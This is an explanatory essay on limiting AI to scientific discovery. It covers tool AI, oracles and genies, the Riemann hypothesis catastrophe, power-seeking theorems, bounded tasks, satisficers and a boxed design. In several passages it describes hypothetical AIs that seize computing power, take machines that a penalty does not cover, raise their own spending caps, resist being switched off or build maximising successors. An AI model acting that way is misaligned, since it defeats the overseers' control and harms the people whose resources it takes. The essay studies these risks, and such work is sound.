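# Could AI be safely limited to scientific discovery? Domain restriction and the problem of bounding open-ended tasks

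## What would it mean to give an AI science but not engineering or logistics?

Domain restriction means limiting an AI to one field by limiting what it learns, what people ask it or what it may output. Some people hope this could make very capable AI safe to use. In one version, an AI better than any human researcher would work only on scientific questions, and people would keep engineering (designing things that have to work) and logistics (getting goods and people to the right place on time) for themselves.

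People propose limiting AI to science because they fear AI systems that act. A system that carries out plans to achieve an aim slightly different from the one its designers intended could do a great deal of damage before anyone stopped it, and it might have reason to resist being stopped. A system that only makes discoveries and reports them looks much less alarming.

There is a good case for limiting an AI to science. A discovery is information, so an AI that prints a proof or the structure of a molecule changes only what its readers know. They can check the result, publish it or keep it secret. If they build something with it, they work through laboratories, firms and regulators that already have ways of catching mistakes, and at a speed that other people can follow. Since the AI need not act in the world, nobody has to teach it everything that people care about before switching it on.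 The benefits would still be large, because much of what people want from advanced AI is knowledge, and humans have long experience of turning knowledge into medicines and machines. In a 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a fellow researcher on the risks of AI, Richard Ngo drew the line between "solving intellectual problems" and "achieving outcomes in the world".

How much safety that line buys depends on which intellectual problems people have in mind.

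### Three assignments

Suppose someone asks such an AI to settle the ABC conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a + b = c and the three whole numbers have no common factor, then c is seldom much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b and c. Or suppose the task is to find a drug for malaria, a mosquito-borne disease whose parasite keeps evolving resistance to the drugs in use. Or suppose the AI has a job that isn't science, such as getting vaccines from an airport to several hundred clinics across a region while the doses are still cold, on days when people are there to receive them.

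| | Settle a conjecture | Find a drug for malaria | Move vaccines through a region |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI must output | A proof or a disproof | Candidate molecules, ways to make them, tests to run on them | A delivery schedule with constant revisions, or direct orders to drivers |
| How people can check it | A simple program verifies every step | Laboratory tests, then animal studies, then trials in patients, over years | They count the doses that arrive; the plan's other consequences are harder to see |
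| How much it must know about people | Almost nothing, unless it has to explain the proof | Human biology, and something about how patients take their pills | A lot: where people live, whom they trust, which officials can close a road |
| Whether it must run experiments | No | Yes, or it must ask people to run them | Not as such, but it must watch what happens and adjust |
| How long it must act | It need not act at all beyond handing over the proof | Through many rounds of testing | For the whole campaign |

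The conjecture is by far the cleanest of these. Every step in a machine-readable proof follows a fixed rule, so a program can confirm the result for readers who don't trust the author or understand the argument. Mathematicians already use such programs, called proof assistants. An ordinary prose proof gives weaker protection. Number theorists, for example, have argued for years over a claimed proof of the ABC conjecture. An AI writing a prose proof would also need to know something about human readers to make the proof clear to them.

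Scientific theory is a step away from this. Imagine that physicists give the AI measurements from a particle collider and ask what law would produce them. Unlike the number theorist, the AI now has to form hypotheses about the real world, but it doesn't collect the data or act on the world. In the exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky rated work of this sort "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science", by which he meant science that includes experiments. An experiment is an action taken on part of the world to see what follows. Choosing a good one means predicting the results of various interventions and picking the one whose results would distinguish between the rival hypotheses.

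"Science" covers proving theorems in a form that a program can check, developing theories that fit existing data, and running laboratory experiments in which the investigator repeatedly intervenes. A safety argument that holds for number theory may not apply to laboratory experiments.

The malaria assignment raises a different difficulty because it begins as science and ends as engineering. Researchers first have to find out which proteins the parasite needs to survive, which is a scientific question. They then have to design a molecule that attacks the parasite, survives the stomach, stays in the blood long enough, keeps in a hot storeroom, costs very little and is safe for small children. This is engineering, because designs can meet those requirements better or worse and there is no single right answer to discover. A rule that permitted science and forbade engineering would stop the project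 partway through, and chemists would disagree about where. The project also involves logistics, since a large drug trial has to recruit patients in many towns and keep them all supplied.

Fields other than science also produce information. An AI could write a delivery schedule and leave people to drive the trucks, and it would have acted in the world no more than when it printed a proof. The hope of safely limiting AI to science therefore combines two restrictions that could be imposed separately, one confining the AI to giving answers and the other confining those answers to science. People who find the idea attractive often argue for the first and assume that they have argued for both.

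### Agents, goals and tasks

An agent is a system that chooses actions for the effects it predicts they will have. It does not need a body or feelings. A thermostat is not an agent, because it makes no predictions. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a very limited agent, because it predicted only effects on a chessboard.

Consequentialist planning makes an agent effective, which means searching over possible actions and picking the ones it predicts will bring about a chosen outcome. (The term is unrelated to consequentialism, the moral theory.) A vaccine scheduler does this explicitly. It generates thousands of ways to assign trucks to roads, predicts how many doses each would deliver, and picks the one with the highest number.

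An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Fuel is an instrumental goal for the vaccine scheduler. So is more computing power, if better predictions lead to better routes, and so, in principle, is preventing a technician from switching the scheduler off. Computing power and continued operation would help with far more kinds of jobs than fuel would, which is why people who study AI risk pay them so much attention.

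A side effect is a change in the world that a system causes by doing a task but that nobody asked for. If the scheduler took every refrigerated truck in the region for vaccination and the meat supply rotted, the loss of the meat would be a side effect. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), gives the example of curing cancer. The instruction has to rule out killing the patients, along with everything else that the person giving it would object to but did not think to mention.

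Tasks also differ in whether they end. A bounded task is one that a system can fully achieve in a limited region and time, with limited effort. An open-ended task has no point at which more time, effort or resources stop improving the result. Arbital adds the condition that, once a bounded task is done, the system must not keep preferring states in which it has put in more effort. For example, the AI running the vaccine campaign could score 1 if at least 200,000 doses reach the clinics by June and 0 otherwise, so that doses beyond 200,000 earn nothing. If its score were instead the number of doses delivered, every additional dose would raise it.

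Science and logistics both include tasks that can be finished. Delivering 200,000 doses by June seems bounded, and so does finding a drug that clears the malaria parasite in nine patients out of ten. But no amount of study would complete the task of understanding malaria, and a search for the best drug could occupy any number of laboratories. If the danger lies in open-endedness, some scientific tasks are more dangerous than a well-specified delivery order.

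### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted advanced AI systems by how they would take direction. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue aims that may be long-term. Asked for a malaria drug, an oracle would name a molecule. A genie told to produce the drug would run the laboratory, hand over the pills and stop. A sovereign with the aim of reducing malaria deaths might make the drug, drain marshes or lobby the minister of health, all without asking for further instructions.

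An AI for science alone is closest to an oracle restricted to a list of permitted questions. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals about what happens, is similar. Very limited oracles already exist. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, repeats his example of the pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and threatens no one. The guide also reports a distinction that matters for science, between an oracle that is a tool with no aims and one that is an agent whose only available actions are its answers. The two could look the same from outside, but the agent would choose its answers for their effects on readers and, through them, on the world.

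Genies appeal to people who doubt that answers alone would be enough. Arbital calls them task-directed AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work). It lists several reasons why they might be easier to make safe than sovereigns. A genie can ask its user what an ambiguous order means, before starting or halfway through. It needs only as much power as the task requires, so its makers can withhold the rest. They also have to describe only what counts as doing this one task safely, instead of everything that people value. The entry still rates this as only a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", and adds that whoever gives a genie orders faces continual temptation.

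According to *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom saw only a fine line between genies and sovereigns. A command such as "rid the continent of malaria", for example, would keep a genie busy for decades. He also held that each of these types could more or less do the work of the others. People who asked an oracle every morning what to do next, and did it, would give it most of a sovereign's influence. The types differ in how people try to keep control, but they could all ultimately accomplish much the same things. Bostrom did see a practical reason to prefer a system that only gives answers. If a genie is so dangerous that its owners must lock it up, they might as well deny it access to the world from the start and ask it for blueprints.

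### Karnofsky's tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky gave an influential defence of AI that informs people and leaves the acting to them. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was evaluating the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI and was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He complained that its staff assumed any general AI would be an agent, and he offered Google Maps as a counterexample. Google Maps considers many routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the suggestion can change a setting or ignore the route. The program is not designed to maximise anything through the driver's choices, so tricking the driver would serve no purpose.

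Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool with two short sets of instructions. Both first use a data set D to calculate which action A would maximize some quantity P. An agent then executes A, while a tool prints a summary that a person can understand, including what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions would also score well. Programmers can leave out the execution if they can separate it from the calculation. He thought they nearly always could, because existing software worked that way. Watson, IBM's quiz program, answered aloud on television, but it could have listed its candidate answers with a score for each. Karnofsky's view that intelligence in general can be divided this way was an intuition, and he said he was not highly confident of it. His appeal to existing software is also weaker now, because companies sell AI systems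 for their ability to carry out tasks on their own.

The most useful part of the essay for science concerns data. Critics had told him that a tool would need to gather information to score its options well, and that gathering information is already a kind of action. He answered that a tool takes its data as fixed. When more data would help, it prints a proposal for collecting them, with reasons, and people decide whether to do so. In the malaria project, the AI would suggest the next test and a chemist would run it or refuse. This arrangement is workable but slow. But he also said that people could stop reviewing particular steps once experience had shown those steps to be reliable, and a laboratory that did this often enough would end up with the agent he wanted to avoid.

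His example, Google Maps, is a logistics program, which is awkward for anyone who wants to allow science and forbid logistics. If the argument for tools succeeds, it also applies to routing vaccine trucks, and restricting the AI to science adds little. If it fails because ranking plans by their results is itself dangerous, the restriction helps only to the extent that science involves less such ranking.

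*Tools versus agents*, an essay on the same distinction, describes one way it might fail. Suppose the tool ranks plans by whether people would agree with its summaries of them. A plan to kill all humans could then reach the top of the list under the summary "cure all humans". This could happen without malice, simply because the search favours plans whose summaries read well. An objective standard for summaries does not obviously help, because the search would sacrifice anything the standard left out. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Yudkowsky classed the proposed system as a planning oracle, and planning was the ability that worried him.

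Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and others the following year, and granted that he had heard a good argument against his own idea, according to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). The argument was that the tool's output might be too complicated for any person to follow, so its users could only trust it or discard it, and a program clever enough to explain the output would itself be an intelligent agent that might manipulate them. How serious this problem is depends on the task. It is minor for a proof of the ABC conjecture, because a program can check the proof without anyone understanding it. Drug trials offer some of the same protection, but they are slow and expensive, and they only catch harms that their designers thought to measure. A plan to reorganise a whole region's transport has no comparable test short of trying it.

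Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic) also took part in the conversation, some of which was about whether a powerful system could answer questions without having goals. In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the problem by asking how good at science an AI could become before it was also good at taking over the world.

Whether the hope is sound depends on two questions. The first is whether anyone can state a bounded task, scientific or not, meaning one that a capable AI would finish while leaving the rest of the world much as it was. The second is whether science is a safer kind of task than engineering or logistics, or whether becoming good enough at finding things out also makes an AI good at getting things done.

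## Why would a purely mathematical goal lead an AI to acquire resources?

One of the oldest warnings from writers on AI risk involves settling a conjecture, which looked like the safest of the three assignments. In it, someone asks a very capable AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a function equals zero, which bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is hard and more computing power would help, so the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everyone.

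The AI in this story pursues computing power as a means to its goal, and people live among, and are made of, matter it can use. It needs no hostility toward them. The ending is lurid, but the reasoning is short enough to write as a formula, and readers can check its few premises one at a time.

### Where the story comes from

People usually credit the story to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, says he once suggested that a program for solving the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. The remark is poorly documented. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, says only that the idea "possibly originates" with him in slightly different words. In a 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's novella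 *True Names*, Minsky did write that a slight accident of careless design could lead powerful machines to put their goals ahead of ours, but his examples were robots and computers from fiction.

The closest thing to a witness is K. Eric Drexler, whose doctoral committee Minsky was chairing in about 1990. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, published some 25 years later, Drexler (2015) recalled a conversation from that time in which Minsky remarked that a machine trying to play perfect chess might adopt the subgoal of converting the resources of the universe into computers.

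The earliest verifiable source for the Riemann version seems to be Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length plan for building an AI that stays benevolent. Yudkowsky examined the story critically and identified two ways it could happen.

One is shortsightedness. The AI works on the proof because a person asked for it, and it grants requests because it is supposed to benefit people, but it fails to notice that dismantling the solar system defeats that purpose. Yudkowsky compared this to putting on shoes before socks. He thought even a crude check on how many grams of matter a plan would affect could catch the mistake. He also expected that an AI able to rebuild the solar system would be clever enough to notice it, and that programmers would see many smaller mistakes of the same kind in the laboratory first.

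The other way is to make the proof the AI's ultimate goal, perhaps its only one. The programmers wanted the proof as a means to something else, and would not have killed six billion people to get it. An AI whose ultimate goal is the proof lacks that context. Making it more intelligent would not help, because killing people to get the proof would not be a mistake by the AI's own standard. Yudkowsky called this design "sheer gibbering stupidity", but added that subtler versions of it were among the most common proposals from people who wanted to control AI or still thought of it as a tool. An AI built to value only scientific discovery would be one of those subtler versions.

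In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this type of failure infrastructure profusion. EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* defines it as turning large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure for some goal, at the expense of humanity's long-term potential. In Bostrom's account, the raw material includes the bodies of the people who once cared about the answer. A weak system with the same goal would fail to prove the theorem. *Superintelligence 12*, from the same reading group as the guide mentioned earlier, points out that failures this bad can happen only after someone has succeeded in building an extraordinarily competent agent.

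Minsky himself found such scenarios hard to take seriously, because he expected AI systems to go through a lot of testing before deployment. Testing is less reassuring about failures that depend on opportunities the laboratory does not offer than about those that show up there.

### Endless goals, finite questions and leftover doubt

The answer depends largely on which mathematical goal the AI has. Suppose it is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. Bostrom used a machine that values only the decimal expansion of pi to show how simple a superintelligent system's goal could be. Calculating pi is open-ended because the digits never run out and a bigger computer can always calculate more of them.

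Proving the Riemann hypothesis can be an open-ended task, even though one proof would settle it. An AI that has not found the proof has only a chance of finding it, and more computing power raises that chance. If the AI prefers a higher chance to a lower one, it has a use for more computing power until it succeeds. The order to deliver 200,000 vaccine doses by June is open-ended in the same way, because a scheduler with a hundred spare trucks is slightly more likely to meet the deadline than one with ninety-nine.

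Finishing the proof may not end the task either. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that its proof contains an error, and that each independent recheck has a 50% chance of catching any error. After ten clean rechecks, the chance of an error falls to about one in 100,000, and after twenty to about one in 100 million. It never reaches zero, so another check always reduces it a little. Bostrom made the same point about an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips. A system that reasons by probabilities would never be completely sure that it had made a million, so it could keep counting them and building better instruments to count them, as long as doing so had no downside for it.

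Machine checking still leaves a small doubt about whether a proof is correct. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, introduced a set of open problems in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). AI systems must settle these problems in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Epoch AI says that Lean surely contains bugs, though it expects false positives to be exceedingly rare. A mathematician would ignore so small a risk, but a system whose only goal was a correct proof would have no reason to.

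In 2001, Yudkowsky described a kind of goal that would escape this problem. Once an AI has fulfilled what he called a once-off goal, no later event can undo it, so the AI's survival no longer helps it achieve the goal. Proving a theorem is a good candidate, because nothing that happens later can change the fact that the AI found a proof. Every action would then score zero, and Yudkowsky guessed that the AI would become inactive, fixate on a leftover subgoal, or act at random. But a once-off goal avoids the problem only if the AI is certain it has succeeded, and an AI that considers its own possible errors would not reach that certainty.

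### How much computing power is worth having

A simple model shows how these pieces fit together. Suppose each additional unit of computing power has the same small chance of cracking the conjecture, whatever the AI has already tried, like one more ticket in an endless lottery. Then the chance of having settled it after c units is

1 − exp(−c/C)

where C measures how hard the problem is. Spending C units gives a 63% chance. The curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens, but it never becomes level. An extra unit always adds (1/C) exp(−c/C), which is above zero however large c grows. An AI whose score is simply the chance of success therefore gains from every further unit. It has no more reason to stop at a thousand data centres than at one.

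Now charge the AI a price k for each unit, so that its score is 1 − exp(−c/C) − kc. It should keep buying until one more unit adds exactly what it costs, which happens when (1/C) exp(−c/C) = k. Solving for c gives

c = C ln(1/(kC))

With C = 100 and k = 0.001, the best amount is about 230 units, for a 90% chance of success.

| Units of computing power | Chance of settling the conjecture | Score at a price of 0.001 per unit |
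|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 0.53 |
| 230 | 90% | 0.67 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | about 0 |

The chance at the stopping point is always 1 − kC, and if kC is 1 or more, the AI should not start. The penalty can be badly wrong and still work. If it is a million times lower, the AI stops at about 1,600 units, roughly seven times as many as before, because the best amount depends on the penalty only through its logarithm.

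The penalty does not limit the AI's total computing power if it applies only to what the AI rents and not to what it takes from other people's machines. If m is the number of units it takes, the score becomes 1 − exp(−(c + m)/C) − kc. The AI then has a reason to steal computing power instead of renting it. Once m passes 230, the AI rents nothing, but it still gains from increasing m, and no term in the formula offsets that gain.

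Besides computing power, a designer might forget to account for electricity, the time of human experts and the AI's own continued operation in the AI's goal. All of these affect its chance of success. If a technician switches off the AI in the example after 100 units, it ends with a score of 0.53 instead of 0.67. Staying on therefore raises its score by 0.14, even though nobody gave it a goal about staying on.

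A penalty on resource use affects the pi machine differently. If digits come in strict proportion to computing power, every unit yields the same benefit. The AI acquires nothing if the penalty per unit exceeds that benefit, and acquires without limit if the penalty is smaller. The 230-unit result depended on diminishing returns as much as on the penalty. For any endless goal without diminishing returns, penalizing resource use leads to either inactivity or unlimited acquisition. People can try to fix this by restating the task so that it ends, or by penalizing all change to the world instead of listed resources, but both fixes raise difficulties of their own.

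### What more computing power has bought in practice

The lottery model assumes that extra computing power helps with hard mathematics. Some of the best public evidence comes from problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models 68 conjectures that were open as of August 2026. Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them as the most interesting and apparently difficult ones left. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof that a Lean checker accepted.

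Four of the models settled none of the conjectures. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, one for $218 and the other for $247. Epoch AI then ran many more attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all attempts, the model settled five of the 68 conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. One of the three additional results disproved a conjecture that Erdős had called perhaps his first serious problem. The disproof cost $405 in one successful attempt and $1,384 in another, and two further attempts failed.

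Spending more did settle more conjectures, as Adamczewski and Bloom concluded, but eleven times the money settled only two and a half times as many. That is a much worse return than the model predicts if every conjecture is equally hard. Two successes in 68 attempts at $300 each would put C at around $10,000. Spreading $220,000 evenly over the conjectures, at about $3,200 each, should then have settled about 19 of them. This calculation is rough, because each attempt started afresh and the money was not spread evenly, but 19 is far more than the 5 that were settled.

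The likely explanation is that the conjectures differ enormously in difficulty. GPT-6 Astra settled one of them in all six attempts, for as little as $47, while another 56 remained unsettled after a total of 172 completed attempts. An AI facing a single hard conjecture does not know C in advance, and each failure is evidence that C is larger than it expected. If computing power has a price, that evidence is a reason to give up. If computing power is free, the AI still does best by continuing and looking for a much bigger computer.

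Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running tally of the same problems, counted 17 of the 68 as solved by October 29, 2026. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI gives no costs for that release, so the later results don't show how much of the progress came from more computing power and how much from a better system.

The $300 budget also capped spending without rewarding GPT-6 Astra for money left unspent, and all 66 of its unsuccessful attempts in the original run reached the limit. A cap blocks access to more computing power but doesn't make it less useful, so an agent that was pursuing the proof and could raise its own cap would have a reason to do so. The agents in this experiment had little opportunity to do that because they worked in a sealed container without network access.

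### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on four premises: the AI's goal concerns the physical world, its model of that world includes the resources, it can act in that world, and it judges that acquiring the resources has no downside.

An AI cannot make the Riemann hypothesis true, because the hypothesis is already either true or false. But it can cause a related event, such as a proof appearing in a file or its own memory recording near-certainty about the answer. An AI that wants one of these events has a goal about the physical world, even though the subject is abstract. Designers can avoid this by building a program that searches for a string of symbols satisfying a rule and never compares futures in which it finds the string with futures in which it does not.

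An ordinary chess program meets none of the first three premises. More processors would have made Deep Blue stronger, and IBM's engineers added some between its 1996 match with Kasparov and the rematch it won. Deep Blue could not have planned to acquire them itself, because no sequence of chess moves leads to more processors. A proof checker is safer still, because it does not choose among actions.

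Minsky imagined a chess machine that, unlike Deep Blue, has a model of the world that includes computers and can acquire them. Both machines play chess, so the narrowness of the subject does not provide the safety. Deep Blue was safe because its model did not include other computers and it had no way to acquire them. Someone who proposes to make an AI safe by restricting it to number theory has to show that the restriction also excludes such knowledge and abilities, and a list of permitted questions does not obviously do so.

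Today's AI mathematicians are harder to classify than either machine. The models that Epoch AI tested had learned from human writing, so they have at least some information about data centres and who owns them. They could run commands, but only inside their container. It is much less clear whether they have the kind of goals about the physical world that the argument requires. Nobody wrote "settle this conjecture" into them as an ultimate value. Companies train such models partly by rewarding successful results, and it is an open question what goals, if any, this gives them.

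### From one goal to most goals

The model shows why one particular goal would favour acquiring resources. Instrumental convergence is the broader claim that a wide range of goals would do so. Yudkowsky described the idea in 2001 under the name of convergent subgoals, and said they were "not a killer problem". His reason was that an AI would not pursue a subgoal that conflicts with its own goal merely because that subgoal suits most other goals.

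Steve Omohundro made the case more forcefully in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which also began with a chess-playing robot. He argued that, unless its designers took special care, the robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Staying on would let it keep winning games, and more hardware would let it search deeper. It would also protect its goal from alteration, since a future version with a different goal would win fewer chess games. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something counteracts them. His argument was informal, and it assumed an agent that was already good at working out what would serve its goal.

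A small example shows the central idea of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), a mathematical paper by Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues. A machine can turn left, where someone switches it off, or right, into a corridor with three rooms, where it must pick one and stay there. If the four endings all differ in value, there are 24 ways to rank them, and one of the three rooms comes first in 18. Someone who knows that the machine acts optimally, but knows nothing about its goal, should therefore put the odds at three to one that it turns right.

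Turner and colleagues defined the power of a situation as, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If the values in the example are random numbers between 0 and 1, the corridor offers 3/4 on average and the off-switch offers 1/2. Their theorems cover environments with a similar symmetry, in which one choice keeps open a copy of every option another choice does, plus others. Across all the ways of rearranging any assignment of rewards in such an environment, the choice with more options is better at least as often as it is worse. In a 2022 follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many non-optimal ways of choosing.

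These are real theorems, but they are about proportions of possible goals. They cannot show whether a particular goal favors keeping options open, or which goals training tends to produce. Keeping options open is also much milder than seizing a power station.

### What the critics dispute

Several philosophers have disputed that results like these justify predicting disaster. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found biases toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires, and toward choices that allow more choices later. He did not find a bias toward acquiring resources as such, or toward self-improvement. He concluded that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligent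 machine.

Part of the reason is that random desires can concern anything, including the means to other ends. An agent with random preferences about how the whole future goes is as likely to dislike a solar system full of computers as to like one. This is a good objection to arguments from "most possible goals", but a weaker one to the Riemann story, because nobody would give a science AI a random goal. An AI that cares only about settling a conjecture is indifferent to everything else, so it has no dislike of computers to offset their usefulness.

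Nathaniel Sharadin raised a more abstract objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024). The argument relies on the claim that acquiring resources would promote almost any goal, and Sharadin asked what it means to promote a goal. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved than it would otherwise have been. On another, what matters is how well the action fits the goal. He argued that neither account leads to the alarming conclusion.

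The computing-power model partly answers his objection. In the model, each unit raises the chance of success by a specified amount, so an agent that maximises that chance needs no further theory of what counts as promoting the goal. But he still has a point, because going from 1,000 units to 1,100 raises the chance of success by only about three in 100,000. That counts as promoting the goal, but almost any competing consideration would outweigh it. The frightening conclusion requires an agent with no competing considerations, and it is fair to doubt that anyone will build one.

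David Thorstad's *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) argued that the leading theorems do not establish that artificial agents are likely to disempower humanity. Power in the theorems' sense comes in degrees, and a machine's preference for a corridor with three rooms over an off-switch is not evidence that it wants to govern anyone. This criticism seems right about the theorems. The lottery model, however, does predict how much an agent would take. An agent that gives up nothing by acquiring resources would take everything within reach. The model assumes that the agent gives up nothing, so the dispute comes down to whether that would be true of the AI.

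In practice, seizing resources is often risky even when the designers forget to include a penalty for it, because people defend what they own. A theorem-prover that tries to take over a data centre may be switched off before it finishes the proof. If it can foresee this, it does better to rent the machines or ask its users for a larger budget. The risk lowers the expected value of taking resources, which can hold a weak system to modest amounts without any change to its goal. But the risk depends on opponents being able to stop the system, so it falls as the system becomes harder to catch.

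## Can a research task be stated so that it ends?

If a task ended, an AI would have no lasting reason to gather resources for it. Most jobs end in the everyday sense, but the definition of a bounded task is stricter. In Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, Yudkowsky wrote that limited space, time and effort must be enough to satisfy the goal "as fully as possible". There must be no endless series of plans in which each takes more effort than the one before and the AI ranks it higher. "Make as many paperclips as possible" fails, and so do many goals that sound modest, including one that Yudkowsky took from a cartoon.

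### The enchanted broomstick

In Disney's version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Yudkowsky imagined a more careful Mickey, who sets a deadline. His broomstick is an agent that picks the plan with the highest expected score. It scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1pm and 0 otherwise.

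The broomstick can never be certain of success, even in what looks like a proper task, because its cameras or memory could be faulty. The cauldron takes up little space, nothing after 1pm counts, and a few buckets earn the top score, but the broomstick is still in the same position as the AI that keeps rechecking its proof.

Suppose the broomstick is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, and another bucket would make it 99.99% sure. Its expected score would rise from 0.999 to 0.9999. The score deducts nothing for water or effort, so the broomstick pours. All the buckets after that can add only 0.0001 in total, but each one still adds something, so the broomstick keeps pouring and floods the workshop.

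Yudkowsky's fix keeps the same score but changes how the broomstick chooses a plan. It may accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron at least 90% full, then carries out that plan and does nothing more. A plan with a 96% chance and one with a 99.99% chance are now equally acceptable, so the broomstick has no reason to keep looking for slightly better plans. Yudkowsky thought that, as far as anyone knew, this finally qualified as a task.

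Flooding the workshop would still satisfy the rule, because it would fill the cauldron with well over 95% probability. So would a plan that filled the cauldron by noon and destroyed the world at two o'clock. The rule removes the broomstick's reason to overdo the job but doesn't give it a reason to hold back. Impact penalties are meant to provide that reason by lowering an AI's score when it changes the world.

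### Subgoals and helper programs

Yudkowsky applied his definition to subgoals as well as goals, because a program with a bounded goal can contain parts whose goals are open-ended. His example was a subprocess that tries to improve memory efficiency as far as possible. In the malaria project, the main program might have to name one molecule that clears the parasite from nine out of ten infected mice. It might use a second program to predict how tightly each molecule binds to one of the parasite's proteins. If the programmers told the second program to make its predictions as accurate as possible, it would have a use for unlimited computing power, even though the main program would not.

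Most subprograms are harmless because, like Deep Blue, they can't model or act on the world outside their task. A routine that sorts a list, for example, doesn't represent data centres and can't rent one. The bounds matter for parts that can plan and act for themselves.

A task's limits also matter for anything the AI sets going. Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) discusses an AI that someone has asked to paint all the cars on Earth pink and do nothing else. That instruction has to rule out building a second AI that paints the cars and then fills the galaxy with pink ones. And if someone presses the stop button while the AI is halfway through making tiny self-copying machines, those machines have to switch off too. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to ask before it developed any new technology or took over any new resources.

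An AI doing research would start many processes, such as long computations, automated experiments and copies of itself working on parts of the problem. A deadline that stops only the main program would leave all of these running.

### Plans that are good enough

The repaired broomstick is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a set level. Stuart Armstrong explained in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) how this differs from maximising a capped score. Suppose each paperclip earns one point and the target is an expected score of nine. A satisficer can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips. A maximiser with a capped score would keep counting its paperclips, like the one in Bostrom's example.

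A satisficer has a minimum standard for plans but no upper limit on how extreme they may be. LessWrong's *Mild optimization* points out that a plan with a 99.999999% chance of success also passes a test that requires only 95%. The satisficer could get such a plan by building a maximiser to do the job or by rewriting itself as one. This might take the satisficer very little effort, even if the maximiser then uses a great deal. Satisficing is called reflectively consistent because a satisficer would approve of building another satisficer, but it is not reflectively stable because it would also approve of building something else.

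Armstrong's title claims more than this argument supports. A satisficer has no preference for becoming a maximiser, and the acceptable plan it picks depends on how it searches. If it tries simple, familiar plans first, it will fill the cauldron with a bucket and stop. But research problems are often unsolved because the familiar plans have failed. If mathematicians have worked on a conjecture for sixty years, few plans with a 95% chance of settling it will be ordinary, and building a much more capable AI might be one of the simplest.

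Lower standards also do little to reduce the tendency to keep options open. Suppose the machine in the earlier example, which can turn left to be switched off or right to choose among three rooms, picks at random between its two favourite endings instead of always taking the best. Across the 24 possible rankings, it still ends up at the off-switch only a quarter of the time. This is why Turner and Tadepalli could extend the original theorems to agents that fall well short of optimal.

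*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a stricter alternative, in which an agent tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. Overshooting is then a failure too, so if the quantity is water poured, flooding the workshop is as much a failure as leaving the cauldron empty. This approach suits tasks that have a right amount. It is hard to apply to a proof, because we would rather have a proof that is more likely to be correct than one that meets a target of 95%.

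### Sessions that end

The broomstick's deadline limited which events counted towards its score, but until then it could still act on anything in the world. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) combined a deadline with a sealed room. Their system, BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), uses reinforcement learning, meaning it receives numerical rewards and learns which actions bring higher ones.

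A human operator sits in the room with the computer. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The session, or episode, has a fixed number of steps and a time limit. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn no reward. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise its reward in the current episode only.

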